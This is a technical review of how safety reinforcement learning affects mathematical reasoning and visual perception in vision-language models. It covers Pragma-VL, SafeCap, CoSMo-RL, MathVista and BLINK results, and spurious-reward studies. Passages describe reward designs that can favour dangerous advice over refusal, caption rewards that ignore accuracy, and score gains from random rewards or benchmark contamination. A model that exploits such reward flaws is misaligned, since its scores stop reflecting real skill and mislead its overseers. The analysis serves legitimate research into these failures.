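Wen and colleagues claim in their abstract that Pragma-VL preserves general capabilities "in areas such as mathematics and knowledge reasoning". The MathVista result suggests there was no large loss, but a single test of this size could miss a drop of about 3 points. The results for other safety RL methods also show no large loss. MathVista scores rose by 1 to 4 points after SafeGRPO and by 0 to 5 after CoSMo-RL, and fell by 2 to 4 after SaFeR-VLM.

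### Why LLaVA's steady score is weak evidence

Wen and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose MathVista score was 24.3 before training. It scored 25.4 after Pragma-VL, 23.4 after DPO on PragmaSafe and between 21.8 and 25.2 after the other methods. The model had very little measurable mathematical ability to lose, so these results offer little reassurance.

Lu and colleagues found that answering multiple-choice questions at random and leaving the rest blank scores 17.9. Guessing frequent answers scores 26.3, which is higher than LLaVA's starting score, so a model could reach LLaVA's score without using the images. GPT-4 scored 26.1 when given the questions without the images.

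LLaVA's results can't confirm that Pragma-VL preserves mathematical reasoning or that DPO damages it. Even if safety training destroyed LLaVA's ability to solve geometry problems, its score might not fall if it guessed sensibly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B started more than 40 points above the guessing baseline, so losing that ability would clearly lower its score.

### Was the safety content responsible?

The largest MathVista loss, 19.4 points, followed DPO training on judgements of which BeaverTails-V answer was more helpful. That training didn't make the model safer overall. The success rate of attacks on MM-SafetyBench rose slightly, from 48.8% to 51.1%, and the model's safety score on SIUO fell from 38.8 to 34.3. Learning to refuse is therefore unlikely to explain this loss.

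The MM-RLHF data can't fully explain the loss in that row either. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), which introduced the dataset, a modified form of DPO cut LLaVA-OV-7B's average rate of unsafe behaviour from 40.2% to 13.9%. Its MathVista score rose by 2.5 and 2.3 points with two ways of prompting and fell by 0.3 with a third. When Wen and colleagues used the same dataset with standard DPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score fell by 17.1 points. The two studies used different starting models and training recipes.

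The recipe is a plausible cause because of what DPO rewards. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ is a scaling factor and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected answer to a tenth. The difference rises from 0 to $\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.1$, or about 1.61, so the loss falls even though the preferred answer has become less likely. The probability taken from both answers goes to other answers, which nobody has rated.

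The recipe in *MM-RLHF* can counter this with an extra loss that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers. It also includes a search for a good learning rate and a frozen vision encoder. The extra loss isn't always necessary, since a 1-billion-parameter InternVL model did better without it and its MathVista scores barely moved. Wen and colleagues don't give the learning rate for their DPO runs, so one possible explanation is that it was too high for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

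The content of the preference pairs probably matters too, since training on pairs about reasoning can improve mathematical reasoning about images. *InternVL3* (2025) used such pairs with Mixed Preference Optimization, a related method. MathVista scores rose from 67.4 to 71.6 in the 8B model and from 74.0 to 79.0 in the 78B model, but fell by 1.4 and 2.0 points in the two smallest models.

### Shorter reasoning, a new format or a lost skill?

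The MathVista scores may have fallen because the model stopped working through problems, states its answers in an unexpected way, or can no longer do the mathematics. Wen and colleagues publish neither response lengths nor an analysis of errors for this test, so all three remain possible.

Shorter reasoning would explain why only the MathVista score fell after DPO on PragmaSafe. GQA, VQAv2, TextVQA and VizWiz mostly need a word or a short phrase, while many MathVista problems take several steps. The text-only results also fit this explanation, since training on DirectRefusal, which has a one-line chain of thought, did far more damage than training on SafeChain. But DirectRefusal also made the model much safer, so the length of the reasoning wasn't the only difference. And PragmaSafe's safety answers are long, so it isn't obvious why training on them would teach a model to be brief.

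A changed format seems less likely to explain the whole loss. The same DPO model improved slightly on tests that require short, exact answers, so it could still follow a required format. MathVista also uses GPT-4 to extract answers from responses with varied wording, and this extraction was more than 99.5% accurate in a check of 200 responses. However, *MM-RLHF* reports that prompting affects scores. Before any preference training, LLaVA-OV-7B scored between 58.8 and 62.5 on MathVista, depending on which of three prompts was used. That 3.7-point range is much smaller than the 15.4-point loss, but preference training could make a model more sensitive to the prompt.

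To test whether the DPO model has lost the skill or only stopped using it by default, researchers could tell both it and the starting model to write out every step, then compare the lengths and scores of their answers. If the DPO model returned to about 67, it would still have the skill. If it wrote solutions as long as the starting model's and still scored 52, it would more likely have lost the skill. Describing each diagram in words would then show whether the model had trouble reading the figure or reasoning from it.

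If Wen and colleagues kept the models' answers, comparing losses across question types could help explain them without new training or sampling. Lu and colleagues label every MathVista question by task, type of reasoning and whether it is multiple choice. Losses concentrated in geometry and word problems would suggest that the reasoning had become shorter or worse. A formatting problem would be more likely if the losses were mainly on questions with free-form numerical answers, across all tasks.

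### What protected mathematics in Pragma-VL?

Wen and colleagues credit the general questions in the reinforcement learning stage and a reward that weighs helpfulness and safety on every kind of question. Both could help, but the model they trained on PragmaSafe with supervised fine-tuning alone had neither feature and lost only 1.3 points on MathVista. So reinforcement learning may not have been what preserved the score.

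Practice is another possible explanation, because PragmaSafe contains mathematics questions with images. But DPO on PragmaSafe still lowered the score by 15.4 points. If the DPO pairs included those questions, practice alone didn't prevent the drop, and the DPO objective or its settings probably caused it. Wen and colleagues don't say how many of the pairs came from general questions.

The component ablation can't settle this question because it covers only safety benchmarks. It compares six versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: encoder training only, supervised fine-tuning only, both of these, GRPO only, supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, and the full method. Running MathVista on these six models would show which stage changes the score, if any does. Testing the role of the general questions would take one more GRPO run that replaces them with safety prompts.

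## Does visual perception get worse?

A model can answer a question about an image incorrectly because it misperceives the image or because it reasons badly from what it correctly perceives. Perception means identifying what an image contains, where things are and how many there are. For example, if a photograph shows seven parked cars and a user asks for the total parking fee at $3 a car, a model that counts six cars and answers $18 has misperceived the image but multiplied correctly. A model that counts seven but answers $24 has made an arithmetic error. A benchmark that checks only the final answer marks both wrong.

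Most perception scores reported so far stayed about the same or improved after safety RL. SafeGRPO's only losses on POPE and IconQA were under one point, and Pragma-VL kept or improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on everyday visual questions. SaFeR-VLM, however, lost 5 to 9 points on POPE. SafeCap has the most detailed perception results, but they are harder to interpret. Its average vision scores after safety RL mostly seem to compare well with one baseline but look only level with another, and one of its models got clearly worse at quick perceptual judgements.

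### Why a reward on text may leave perception unguarded

Even a reward for correct answers trains perception only indirectly. *Perception-R1* (2025) points out that a model can reach the right answer after misreading the image, and the reward then reinforces the misreading too. It therefore adds a second reward, for which a language model compares the response with a list of visual facts about the image.

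A safety reward is usually a looser check on perception. If a user asks how to hurt someone with the knife in a photograph, refusing is right whether the model identifies it as a bread knife or a hunting knife.

Researchers can measure perception separately during training. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) did this for reinforcement learning on geometry problems, using checklists of questions about each figure that were scored whether or not the final answer was right. *See, Think, Use* (2026) tests three things: seeing, by having the model draw a box around every instance of an object; thinking, by having it answer from a written description; and whether its answers follow its own perception, by showing it pairs of images that call for different answers. Nobody appears to have published either kind of measurement for a model before and after safety RL.

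### How SafeCap rewards answers and captions

Ma and colleagues trained the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, each in an instruction-tuned form and a "Base" form. For every prompt in the SPA-VL safety dataset, the model writes a caption of the image between two tags and then answers the user. A text-only judge, gpt-oss-20b, scores the answer from 0 to 5 for how well it meets the user's legitimate needs ($u$) and from 0 to 5 for risk ($h$). The answer reward is

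$$R_{\text{ans}} = u \times \gamma^h$$

with γ set to 0.35, so each extra point of risk removes 65% of the reward. Suppose the image shows a plugged-in radio on the rim of a full bath, and the user asks where to put it for the best sound. With invented scores, the rewards would be:

| Answer | u | h | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about electrocution and suggests a battery speaker | 4 | 0 | 4.00 |
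| The same advice with a careless remark | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Recommends a spot on the rim | 5 | 4 | 0.08 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ma and colleagues chose multiplication over a linear score such as $u - \beta h$ because that can turn negative for risky answers, which makes an empty refusal look good by comparison. Oddly, their formula gives the bare refusal a slightly lower score than the dangerous advice. If a group contained only those two kinds of answer, normalization would turn the small gap into a full-sized advantage for the dangerous one. The trained models became safer in the caption-first format, so such groups were presumably rare.

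The caption has a separate reward:

$$R_{\text{cap}} = g \times u_c$$

Here $u_c$ is a score from 0 to 5 for how much the caption covers, including objects, colours, counts, positions, setting and visible text. For $g$, a frozen text-only model, Qwen3-4B, answers the same question from the caption, and the judge compares the two answers. If both recognise a risk, or if neither does and neither gives unsafe advice, $g$ is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

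A caption that leaves out the water might lead the text-only model to recommend the rim while the trained model warns against it. The caption then earns nothing, however detailed it is. But a caption that mentions the plug and the water can earn the full 5 points even if it gets everything else wrong, describing a red radio on the right instead of a black one on the left, beside three towels that don't exist. This is possible because the judge never sees the image and is instructed not to assess factual correctness. The reward therefore protects details that change the safety decision, but for other details it favours coverage over accuracy.

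Ma and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to avoid using a vision model as the judge because it could also misread images, and they saw no systematic hallucination when they inspected rollouts during training. *CapRL*, the captioning method that inspired theirs, ties the reward more closely to the facts. It rewards a caption when a text-only model can use it to correctly answer multiple-choice questions about the image.

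The final advantage combines three scores, each normalized within the group of rollouts. The answer score has a weight of 1, and the caption and format scores each have a weight of 0.5.

### What happened to the vision scores

Ma and colleagues tested each model in three formats. In the direct format, the model answers without first describing the image. In the caption-first format, it describes the image and then answers, as in training. In the caption-only format, the text-only model answers from the caption.

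The evaluation used six vision benchmarks: MM-Vet, BLINK, MMStar, MMVP, ERQA and VPCT. MMVP tests visual details that models often miss. ERQA has questions about physical scenes of the kind a robot might face. In VPCT, the model sees a ball on a set of ramps and has to predict which of three buckets it will land in, so random guessing scores about 33%.

| Model | Format and stage | MM-Vet | BLINK | MMVP | ERQA | VPCT | MMStar | Average |
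|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Direct, before | 61.33 | 51.19 | 46.00 | 35.25 | 30.00 | 67.33 | 48.52 |
| 2B | Caption-first, before | 59.80 | 40.86 | 46.00 | 32.25 | 34.00 | 60.60 | 45.59 |
| 2B | Caption-first, after | 62.85 | 51.58 | 52.00 | 36.50 | 44.00 | 64.80 | 51.96 |
| 2B-Base | Direct, before | 62.40 | 43.48 | 43.33 | 37.50 | 28.00 | 62.20 | 46.15 |
| 2B-Base | Caption-first, before | 45.93 | 19.63 | 53.33 | 34.50 | 24.00 | 56.47 | 38.98 |
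| 2B-Base | Caption-first, after | 57.10 | 40.15 | 48.67 | 41.00 | 31.00 | 58.80 | 46.12 |
| 4B | Direct, before | 68.45 | 57.13 | 60.67 | 44.75 | 33.00 | 74.60 | 56.43 |
| 4B | Caption-first, before | 65.97 | 51.95 | 49.33 | 44.00 | 33.00 | 67.60 | 51.98 |
| 4B | Caption-first, after | 66.55 | 57.70 | 57.33 | 44.75 | 40.00 | 72.60 | 56.49 |
| 4B-Base | Direct, before | 68.34 | 57.25 | 47.33 | 43.00 | 34.00 | 70.13 | 53.34 |
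| 4B-Base | Caption-first, before | 63.18 | 50.19 | 60.67 | 40.50 | 34.00 | 70.27 | 53.13 |
| 4B-Base | Caption-first, after | 64.60 | 52.15 | 60.67 | 38.75 | 31.00 | 71.13 | 53.05 |

After training, 20 of the 24 scores were higher than the scores for caption-first answers before training, and three were lower. MMVP fell by 4.7 points in 2B-Base, while ERQA fell by 1.8 and VPCT by 3.0 in 4B-Base. Ma and colleagues base their claim that vision scores held steady or improved on this comparison.

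But asking for a caption had already lowered every model's average before any training. The untrained 4B model scored 56.43 when it answered directly and 51.98 when asked for a caption. Safety RL raised the captioning score to 56.49, which is 4.5 points above the captioning baseline but only 0.06 above the untrained model's direct-answer score. If the trained model had only matched the captioning baseline, it would still have scored about 4.5 points below those direct answers.

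After training, 11 of the 24 scores were lower than those from direct answers before training. MM-Vet fell in three models, by 1.9 to 5.3 points, and MMStar fell in three, by 2.0 to 3.4 points. BLINK fell by 3.3 points in 2B-Base and 5.1 in 4B-Base. MMVP fell by 3.3 points in the 4B model. In 4B-Base, ERQA fell by 4.3 points and VPCT by 3.0.

The choice of baseline also affects the safety results. The untrained 4B model averaged 57.00 on the safety benchmarks with direct answers, and the trained model averaged 57.06 with captions. The 2B model became less safe on the same comparison, falling from 51.22 to 45.98. SafeCap's clear safety gains are in the Base models, where the averages rose from 35.04 to 45.40 and from 38.31 to 59.39.

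Some of the vision gains are also unreliable. VPCT scores were close to chance before training, and their standard deviation was 7.4 points across three shorter training runs of 4B-Base with different random seeds. Without VPCT, the 4B model's average falls from 61.1 for direct answers before training to 59.8 for captioned answers afterwards. The 2B-Base model's BLINK score of 19.63 is below chance, since guessing on questions with at most four options would score at least 25. The model was probably failing to give usable answers, so its 20-point recovery may not reflect better visual perception.

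### Direct answers after training

The caption-first results don't show whether training harmed the ability to answer directly. When 4B-Base answered directly, its vision average fell only from 53.34 to 52.83, but its BLINK score fell from 57.25 to 52.98. MM-Vet fell by 1.9 points, MMStar by 1.1 and ERQA by 0.8. MMVP didn't change, and the unreliable VPCT score rose by 5.

The clearest regression in the study is on BLINK. Scores had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across the three repeated runs, so the drop of more than 4 points is unlikely to be due to the random seed. Refusals can't explain the drop, at least with captions, because SafeCap refused only 0.3% of BLINK questions in that format. A safety reward also provides little incentive to preserve the skills that BLINK tests.

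The caption-only average for 4B-Base rose slightly, from 44.29 to 45.14. MMVP rose by 2.7 points and VPCT by 5.0, while ERQA fell by 1.5. These scores depend heavily on the model that reads the captions. When Ma and colleagues gave the same captions to the larger Qwen3-14B, the MMVP score fell from 32.67 to 16.00, even though the trained model's vision had not changed.

They also removed the caption reward and found that the vision average fell by 2.4 points with captions and 1.9 without. So a reward that ignores accuracy may still help visual performance, perhaps because it gives the model practice at describing images. The evidence is weak because the average varied by about 1.5 points between seeds.

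### Other safety training on the same model

Ma and colleagues trained 4B-Base on the same SPA-VL data with SFT and DPO for the same number of steps. The table gives averages over five safety benchmarks and the six vision benchmarks.

| Training | Safety, direct | Vision, direct | Safety, caption-first | Vision, caption-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.31 | 53.34 | 40.43 | 53.13 |
| SFT | 42.23 | 50.20 | 43.19 | 46.87 |
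| DPO | 39.47 | 54.45 | 41.36 | 52.67 |
| SafeCap | 50.77 | 52.83 | 59.39 | 53.05 |

SFT damaged vision the most. Its direct BLINK score fell by 12.4 points and its MM-Vet score by 15.1, although MMVP rose by 17.3. The SFT model also often wrote malformed caption tags, which may partly explain its low caption-first average. DPO preserved vision at least as well as SafeCap but made the model barely safer, so it is a poor test of how a large safety improvement affects vision. SafeCap has the best trade-off here, since its direct safety score rose by 12.5 points while its average vision score fell by about half a point.

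That trade-off depends on the training data. When trained on the SafeGRPO dataset, SafeCap averaged 46.86 on safety with direct answers and 55.06 with captions, compared with 44.98 and 41.27 for SafeGRPO. But SafeCap's loss of direct perception was about eight times as large as when it was trained on SPA-VL, with the same starting model and number of steps. A good result on one safety dataset therefore doesn't show that a method preserves direct perception.

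### Does longer reasoning weaken perception?

Many safety methods teach a model to write more before it answers, which could affect perception regardless of the safety content. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu et al., 2026) compared direct and step-by-step answers from 14 vision-language models. Step-by-step answers scored 6.1 points higher on mathematics but 4.6 points lower on locating objects and 4.8 points lower on counting them. The models included Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4.1, which are now old, but newer work has found the same problem on some tasks. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), turning on a "thinking" mode lowered the average accuracy of 12 models on questions about volume from 29.2% to 20.2%.

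Training a model to reason seems to have a similar effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more on five perception benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters, four models trained only with reinforcement learning scored 60.3% to 63.3% on a set of perception questions, while two that went through SFT first scored 55.7% and 59.2%. The smaller models didn't follow this pattern, and all the models had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training algorithm.

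Liu and colleagues recorded a single model's average internal activations during long and short reasoning, then made its reasoning longer or shorter by adding a multiple of the difference while it wrote. Accuracy generally rose and then fell as reasoning grew, and removing the reasoning entirely lowered scores on both mathematical and perception questions. Reasoning therefore helps perception only up to a point. Mathematical questions benefited from longer reasoning than perception questions did.

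Their explanation is that long reasoning draws the model's attention away from the image. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, likewise found that reasoning models gave less attention to image tokens than their base model did. But some decline is expected because attention weights sum to 1, so attention to new tokens leaves less for the image and prompt. If a model spread its attention evenly over 500 image tokens and 100 prompt tokens, the image would receive 83% of it. After 900 more tokens of reasoning, the image would receive 33%, even though the model still weighted every token equally.

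A better test is to remove the image partway through the response. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, deleted every image token from the models' memory after a set number of generated tokens. On the mathematics benchmark WeMath, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 68.85 with the image available throughout, 60.23 when it was removed after 50 tokens, and 67.99 when it was removed after 200. Most of the eight models showed the same pattern, which means they had already extracted most of what they needed from the image. The question's tokens stayed in memory and may have carried visual information, since the model had processed them after the image.

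There are exceptions, such as Qwen3-VL-32B, which fell from 51.56 to 45.98 on a visual logic benchmark when the image was removed after 200 tokens. On HallusionBench, a test of illusions and hallucination, few answers seem to have reached 200 tokens, so the stable scores are weak evidence. Still, the overall results weaken the idea that falling attention to the image is itself a loss of perception. An early misreading of the image may matter more. Fang and colleagues found that answers usually contained hallucinations when the reasoning before them did, and almost never otherwise.

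Other explanations for the errors don't involve neglect of the image. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) names "divergent thinking" as a key cause. In *You Only Think Once* (2026), small Qwen3.5 models often failed in thinking mode because they never finished. When they stalled, they were repeatedly rechecking ambiguous labels and marks in the figure without seeing them any better. SafeCap's format reward requires a response to finish within the length limit, so some of its recovery in caption-first scores could come from teaching models to stop.

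Good direct answers don't prove good perception either. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026), blurring or removing medical images hurt step-by-step answers more than direct ones, which suggests that the direct answers relied more on clues in the text.

The practical risk of safety RL is that the model will always reason before answering, which can cause errors that direct answers avoid, as Lai and colleagues' POPE results showed. SafeCap added only about 100 tokens to 4B-Base's average response, so excessive length is unlikely to explain that model's drop on BLINK, which also appeared when it answered directly.

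### Pointing at objects

Pointing tests perception more directly than most benchmarks do because the answer is a location in the image. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* measured pointing before and after safety training on PointArena, a 982-item benchmark. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.5% before and 65.4% after learning to refuse in plain text. VisionReasoner-7B went from 62.4% to 64.1%. Neither change is distinguishable from chance, and Qwen3-VL-8B's score on each sub-skill changed by at most 3.5 points.

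This experiment used supervised fine-tuning with a frozen vision encoder, not safety RL. Removing every training example with coordinates reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's score to 6.7%, but the model scored 52.5% when its refusals still contained dummy coordinates. The refusals were otherwise similar, so most of the drop probably came from the model no longer tending to answer with coordinates, and it may still have been able to locate the objects.

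### How reliable is perception to begin with?

Perception remains a weak point for much stronger models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less on these questions than on text and symbolic ones, so a model that loses some perception in safety training may not be able to compensate by reasoning longer.

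The 73% figure partly reflects how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. For each original question, at least one of five selected models had to answer incorrectly at least once in four attempts, so the set focuses on known weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which chose its 2,876 perception questions by whether people could solve them, also found consistent weaknesses in current models. Neither benchmark compares models before and after safety training.

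Kelly and colleagues also show why a small loss could matter. Their five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get four questions in a row right 88.5% of the time, and one with 95% would do so 81.5% of the time. A two-point loss, which most of the studies above would dismiss as noise, would then lower reliability by seven points.

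## Does learning to reason about safety improve general visual reasoning?

Some developers claim that safety training can improve general reasoning as well as preserve it. Ding and colleagues describe safety and capability as growing together, and Xia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write in *MSR-Align* that their safety data preserves or even enhances general reasoning. SafeGRPO's small gains after training on safety prompts alone fit this view. But the few experiments with useful controls mostly support other explanations, and no published study appears to have compared safety RL with the same training using meaningless rewards.

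### What the shared-reasoning claim says

According to the shared-reasoning claim, safety questions and ordinary visual questions use the same skills, so practice on the first kind improves answers to the second. Suppose a photograph shows a stepladder on a wheeled platform, and a user asks which rung to stand on to change a light bulb. To answer safely, the model has to describe the picture accurately, connect the wheels with the plan to climb, and check whether its advice could cause a fall. Another user uploads a train timetable and asks whether the 9:40 will arrive in time for a meeting at 11. The model has to read the arrival time, connect it with the meeting, and check that its conclusion follows.

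Ding and colleagues mostly argue that better general reasoning can make a model safer. That could be true even if safety training did not improve general reasoning, so their argument gives no reason to expect training on safety prompts to raise a mathematics score.

A higher general score after safety training could also have at least four other causes:

| Explanation | Why the score rises | How to test it |
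|---|---|---|
| General data | The model practised similar questions | Remove those questions from training |
| Better-formed answers | The benchmark's software recognises more of the answers | Reward only the format |
| More or less text | Long reasoning helps mathematics, while short answers can help perception | Compare answers of equal length |
| Existing skills drawn out | The model more often uses a method it already knew | Train with random rewards |

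### Gains from random rewards

The last explanation sounds the least likely, but it has striking evidence behind it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained text-only models on mathematics problems with GRPO, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4 on MATH-500, improved with all of them:

| What earned the reward | Change in MATH-500 score |
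|---|---|
| A correct answer | +29.1 |
| The answer the starting model gave most often | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing (each answer had a 50% chance of a reward) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Random rewards don't depend on the answer, so the updates they produce should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping rule. Once a token's probability rises above a permitted band around its starting value, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases. Below the band, it does the reverse. With a band of 20% either way, a token that starts at a probability of 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which it can never reach. Clipping can therefore block decreases for that token but never increases, so random rewards tend to make likely tokens even more likely.

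For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one likely habit was writing solutions as Python code, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% or more afterwards. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of its other answers. At those accuracies, using code in 90% of answers would have added about 8 points, and using it in every answer 11.5. The increase in code use therefore accounts for at most about half of the 21.4-point gain.

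Memorised test questions may account for some of the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed none. They then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady gains. They also found that much of its apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat template, since the untrained model scored far better without one.

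The role of contamination is also unsettled. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) proposes a model of why spurious rewards can help even without contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats random-reward training as a way to measure what a model can already do. It trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, considers the cause an open question because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings.

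These findings are a warning for safety RL because many of its experiments use Qwen models and old benchmarks. SafeGRPO produced its largest gain on MathVista, a 2023 benchmark older than the Qwen3-VL model that improved. However, Shao and colleagues found that almost no reward did much to improve models that had already been through reinforcement learning, as the Qwen3-VL-Thinking models had. SafeGRPO's small gains could come from drawing out existing skills, but a 20-point gain from this would be surprising in those models.

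### Visual scores can rise without training images

The same problem occurs with images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, rewarding correct answers and the right format. They also trained a version with every image replaced by a plain gray canvas. When tested with real images, the model trained on real images gained 23.8 points and the one trained on gray canvases gained 12.5. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training on gray canvases produced 78% of the gain from real images.

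Training on gray canvases helped even on questions where the software could already extract an answer from the starting model's response. The gain on those questions was 51% as large as the gain from training on real images, so better-formed answers can't explain all of the improvement. A safety-trained model could likewise improve on MathVista without learning anything from the photographs in its safety prompts.

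Ye and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use an image when the reward depends on it. They trained a 7B model on plots of labelled points, with questions such as "What is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?" Its accuracy on plots more crowded than any in its training rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. At an earlier checkpoint, training on real plots had produced a gain of 32.3 points, while training on gray canvases had produced essentially no gain. When they added a caption from which the model could read the answer, the gain at that checkpoint fell to 12.0 points.

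So a model learns much less about looking at the image when it can earn the reward from the text. This makes the case for shared reasoning weaker for safety prompts whose wording makes refusal the obvious response, and stronger for prompts like the one about the stepladder, where the danger is only in the picture.

Even the skill that Ye and colleagues taught transferred only narrowly. Accuracy on separately built coordinate tasks rose by 18 points or more, but scores on marked plots and tables in other visual styles changed by at most 5.3 points. After 30 training steps on the plots alone, the model's accuracy on ordinary visual questions fell from 50.9% to 41.9%, mainly on multiple-choice questions. If learning to read one kind of plot helps so little with another, learning to spot hazards in photographs may also do little for geometry.

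*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) offers some support for the idea that learning to reason about safety could improve general visual reasoning. It studied three families of vision-language models trained for ordinary reasoning, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. Average benchmark scores rose at each stage, but separate measures of vision and text-only reasoning did not rise consistently. Transplanting the middle and late layers changed by reinforcement learning into the supervised models mainly improved their reasoning and their use of visual information in that reasoning. Safety RL might also strengthen this link between vision and reasoning, since a model that notices the wheels under a ladder still has to take them into account in its advice. Nobody has yet run this analysis on a safety-trained model.

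### What CoSMo-RL's reward ablation shows

CoSMo-RL's general gains aren't a test of the shared-reasoning claim because its training included so many general questions. Ding and colleagues also retrained the 72B model without some of the reward terms, and this ablation is more informative. Of these terms, visual focus is the closest to describing the image, the first skill in the claim.

MSSBench, one of the safety tests, pairs similar requests with safe and unsafe scenes. Higher scores are better in every column:

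| Version | MSSBench, safe scenes | MSSBench, unsafe scenes | GAOKAO-MM | MMMU | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 86.50 | 55.33 | 79.93 | 70.89 | 64.25 |
| No visual-focus term | 89.17 | 38.50 | 78.64 | 72.00 | 64.18 |
| No helpful term | 94.17 | 44.00 | 76.93 | 71.89 | 63.98 |
| Neither term | 69.83 | 71.00 | 77.40 | 71.68 | 63.87 |

Removing the visual-focus reward raised MMMU by 1.11 points, lowered GAOKAO-MM by 1.29 and left OlympiadBench almost unchanged. The average of the three changed by less than 0.1 points. MMMU's validation set has 900 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 2 points, which is larger than the MMMU gain. The visual-focus reward therefore had no consistent effect on general scores.

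Removing the reward did seem to affect safety, since the score on unsafe scenes fell by almost 17 points. If the reward had been teaching a visual skill that general questions also use, some of that loss should have appeared on MMMU. Ding and colleagues also tried training on images and text one after the other, in both orders. Safety behaviour can apparently change a lot without a comparable change in general reasoning. Across all six versions of the model, scores on unsafe scenes ranged from 23 to 71, while the average of the three general tests stayed between 70.1 and 71.7.

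This table supports only tentative conclusions. Every version was still trained on safety prompts with a safety reward, so the ablation tests parts of the reward and not safety reasoning as a whole. Removing the visual-focus term also lowered the score on FLAMES, which was designed for text-only models, from 82.82 to 62.82, but removing both terms brought it back to 83.12. This may be because single training runs vary a lot. The paper's account is also confusing. It describes the model without the visual-focus term as overly cautious, but by the paper's scoring, that model handled more safe scenes correctly and fewer unsafe ones.

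### Supervised training on safety reasoning

Other evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on written safety reasoning. A clear gain in general visual reasoning after this training would show that safety reasoning can transfer, but a loss wouldn't imply that safety RL also causes one.

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from CoSMo-RL's, reports the most favourable result. The questions in its Multi-Image Safety (MIS) dataset require a model to reason about several images together. After fine-tuning on MIS, InternVL2.5-8B's average accuracy on five general benchmarks rose by 0.83%. This small gain is good evidence that the training did little harm, but without a control it is almost no evidence of why the score rose.

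MSR-Align is a closer match to the shared-reasoning claim. Each example identifies the relevant parts of the image, links them and the request to a written safety rule, and then justifies the decision. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned three small reasoning models on it and broke down their MM-Vet scores by skill:

| Skill | R1-VL before | R1-VL after | InternVL2.5-1B before | InternVL2.5-1B after | VLM-R1 before | VLM-R1 after |
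|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 29.3 | 28.8 | 33.2 | 30.3 | 39.0 | 36.7 |
| Reading text | 28.6 | 32.7 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 40.8 | 39.6 |
| Knowledge | 20.5 | 18.3 | 20.4 | 18.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| Writing | 20.4 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 19.1 | 26.6 | 25.3 |
| Spatial awareness | 21.3 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 27.7 | 33.2 | 31.7 |
| Mathematics | 9.6 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 10.4 |
| Total | 29.3 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 30.0 | 38.6 | 36.1 |

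All three MM-Vet totals fell, by 0.4 to 2.5 points, as did 15 of the 18 skill scores, so "preserving or enhancing" is too generous a description. The benchmark has only 218 questions, so most of the changes could be noise, but more scores should have risen if the true effect were positive.

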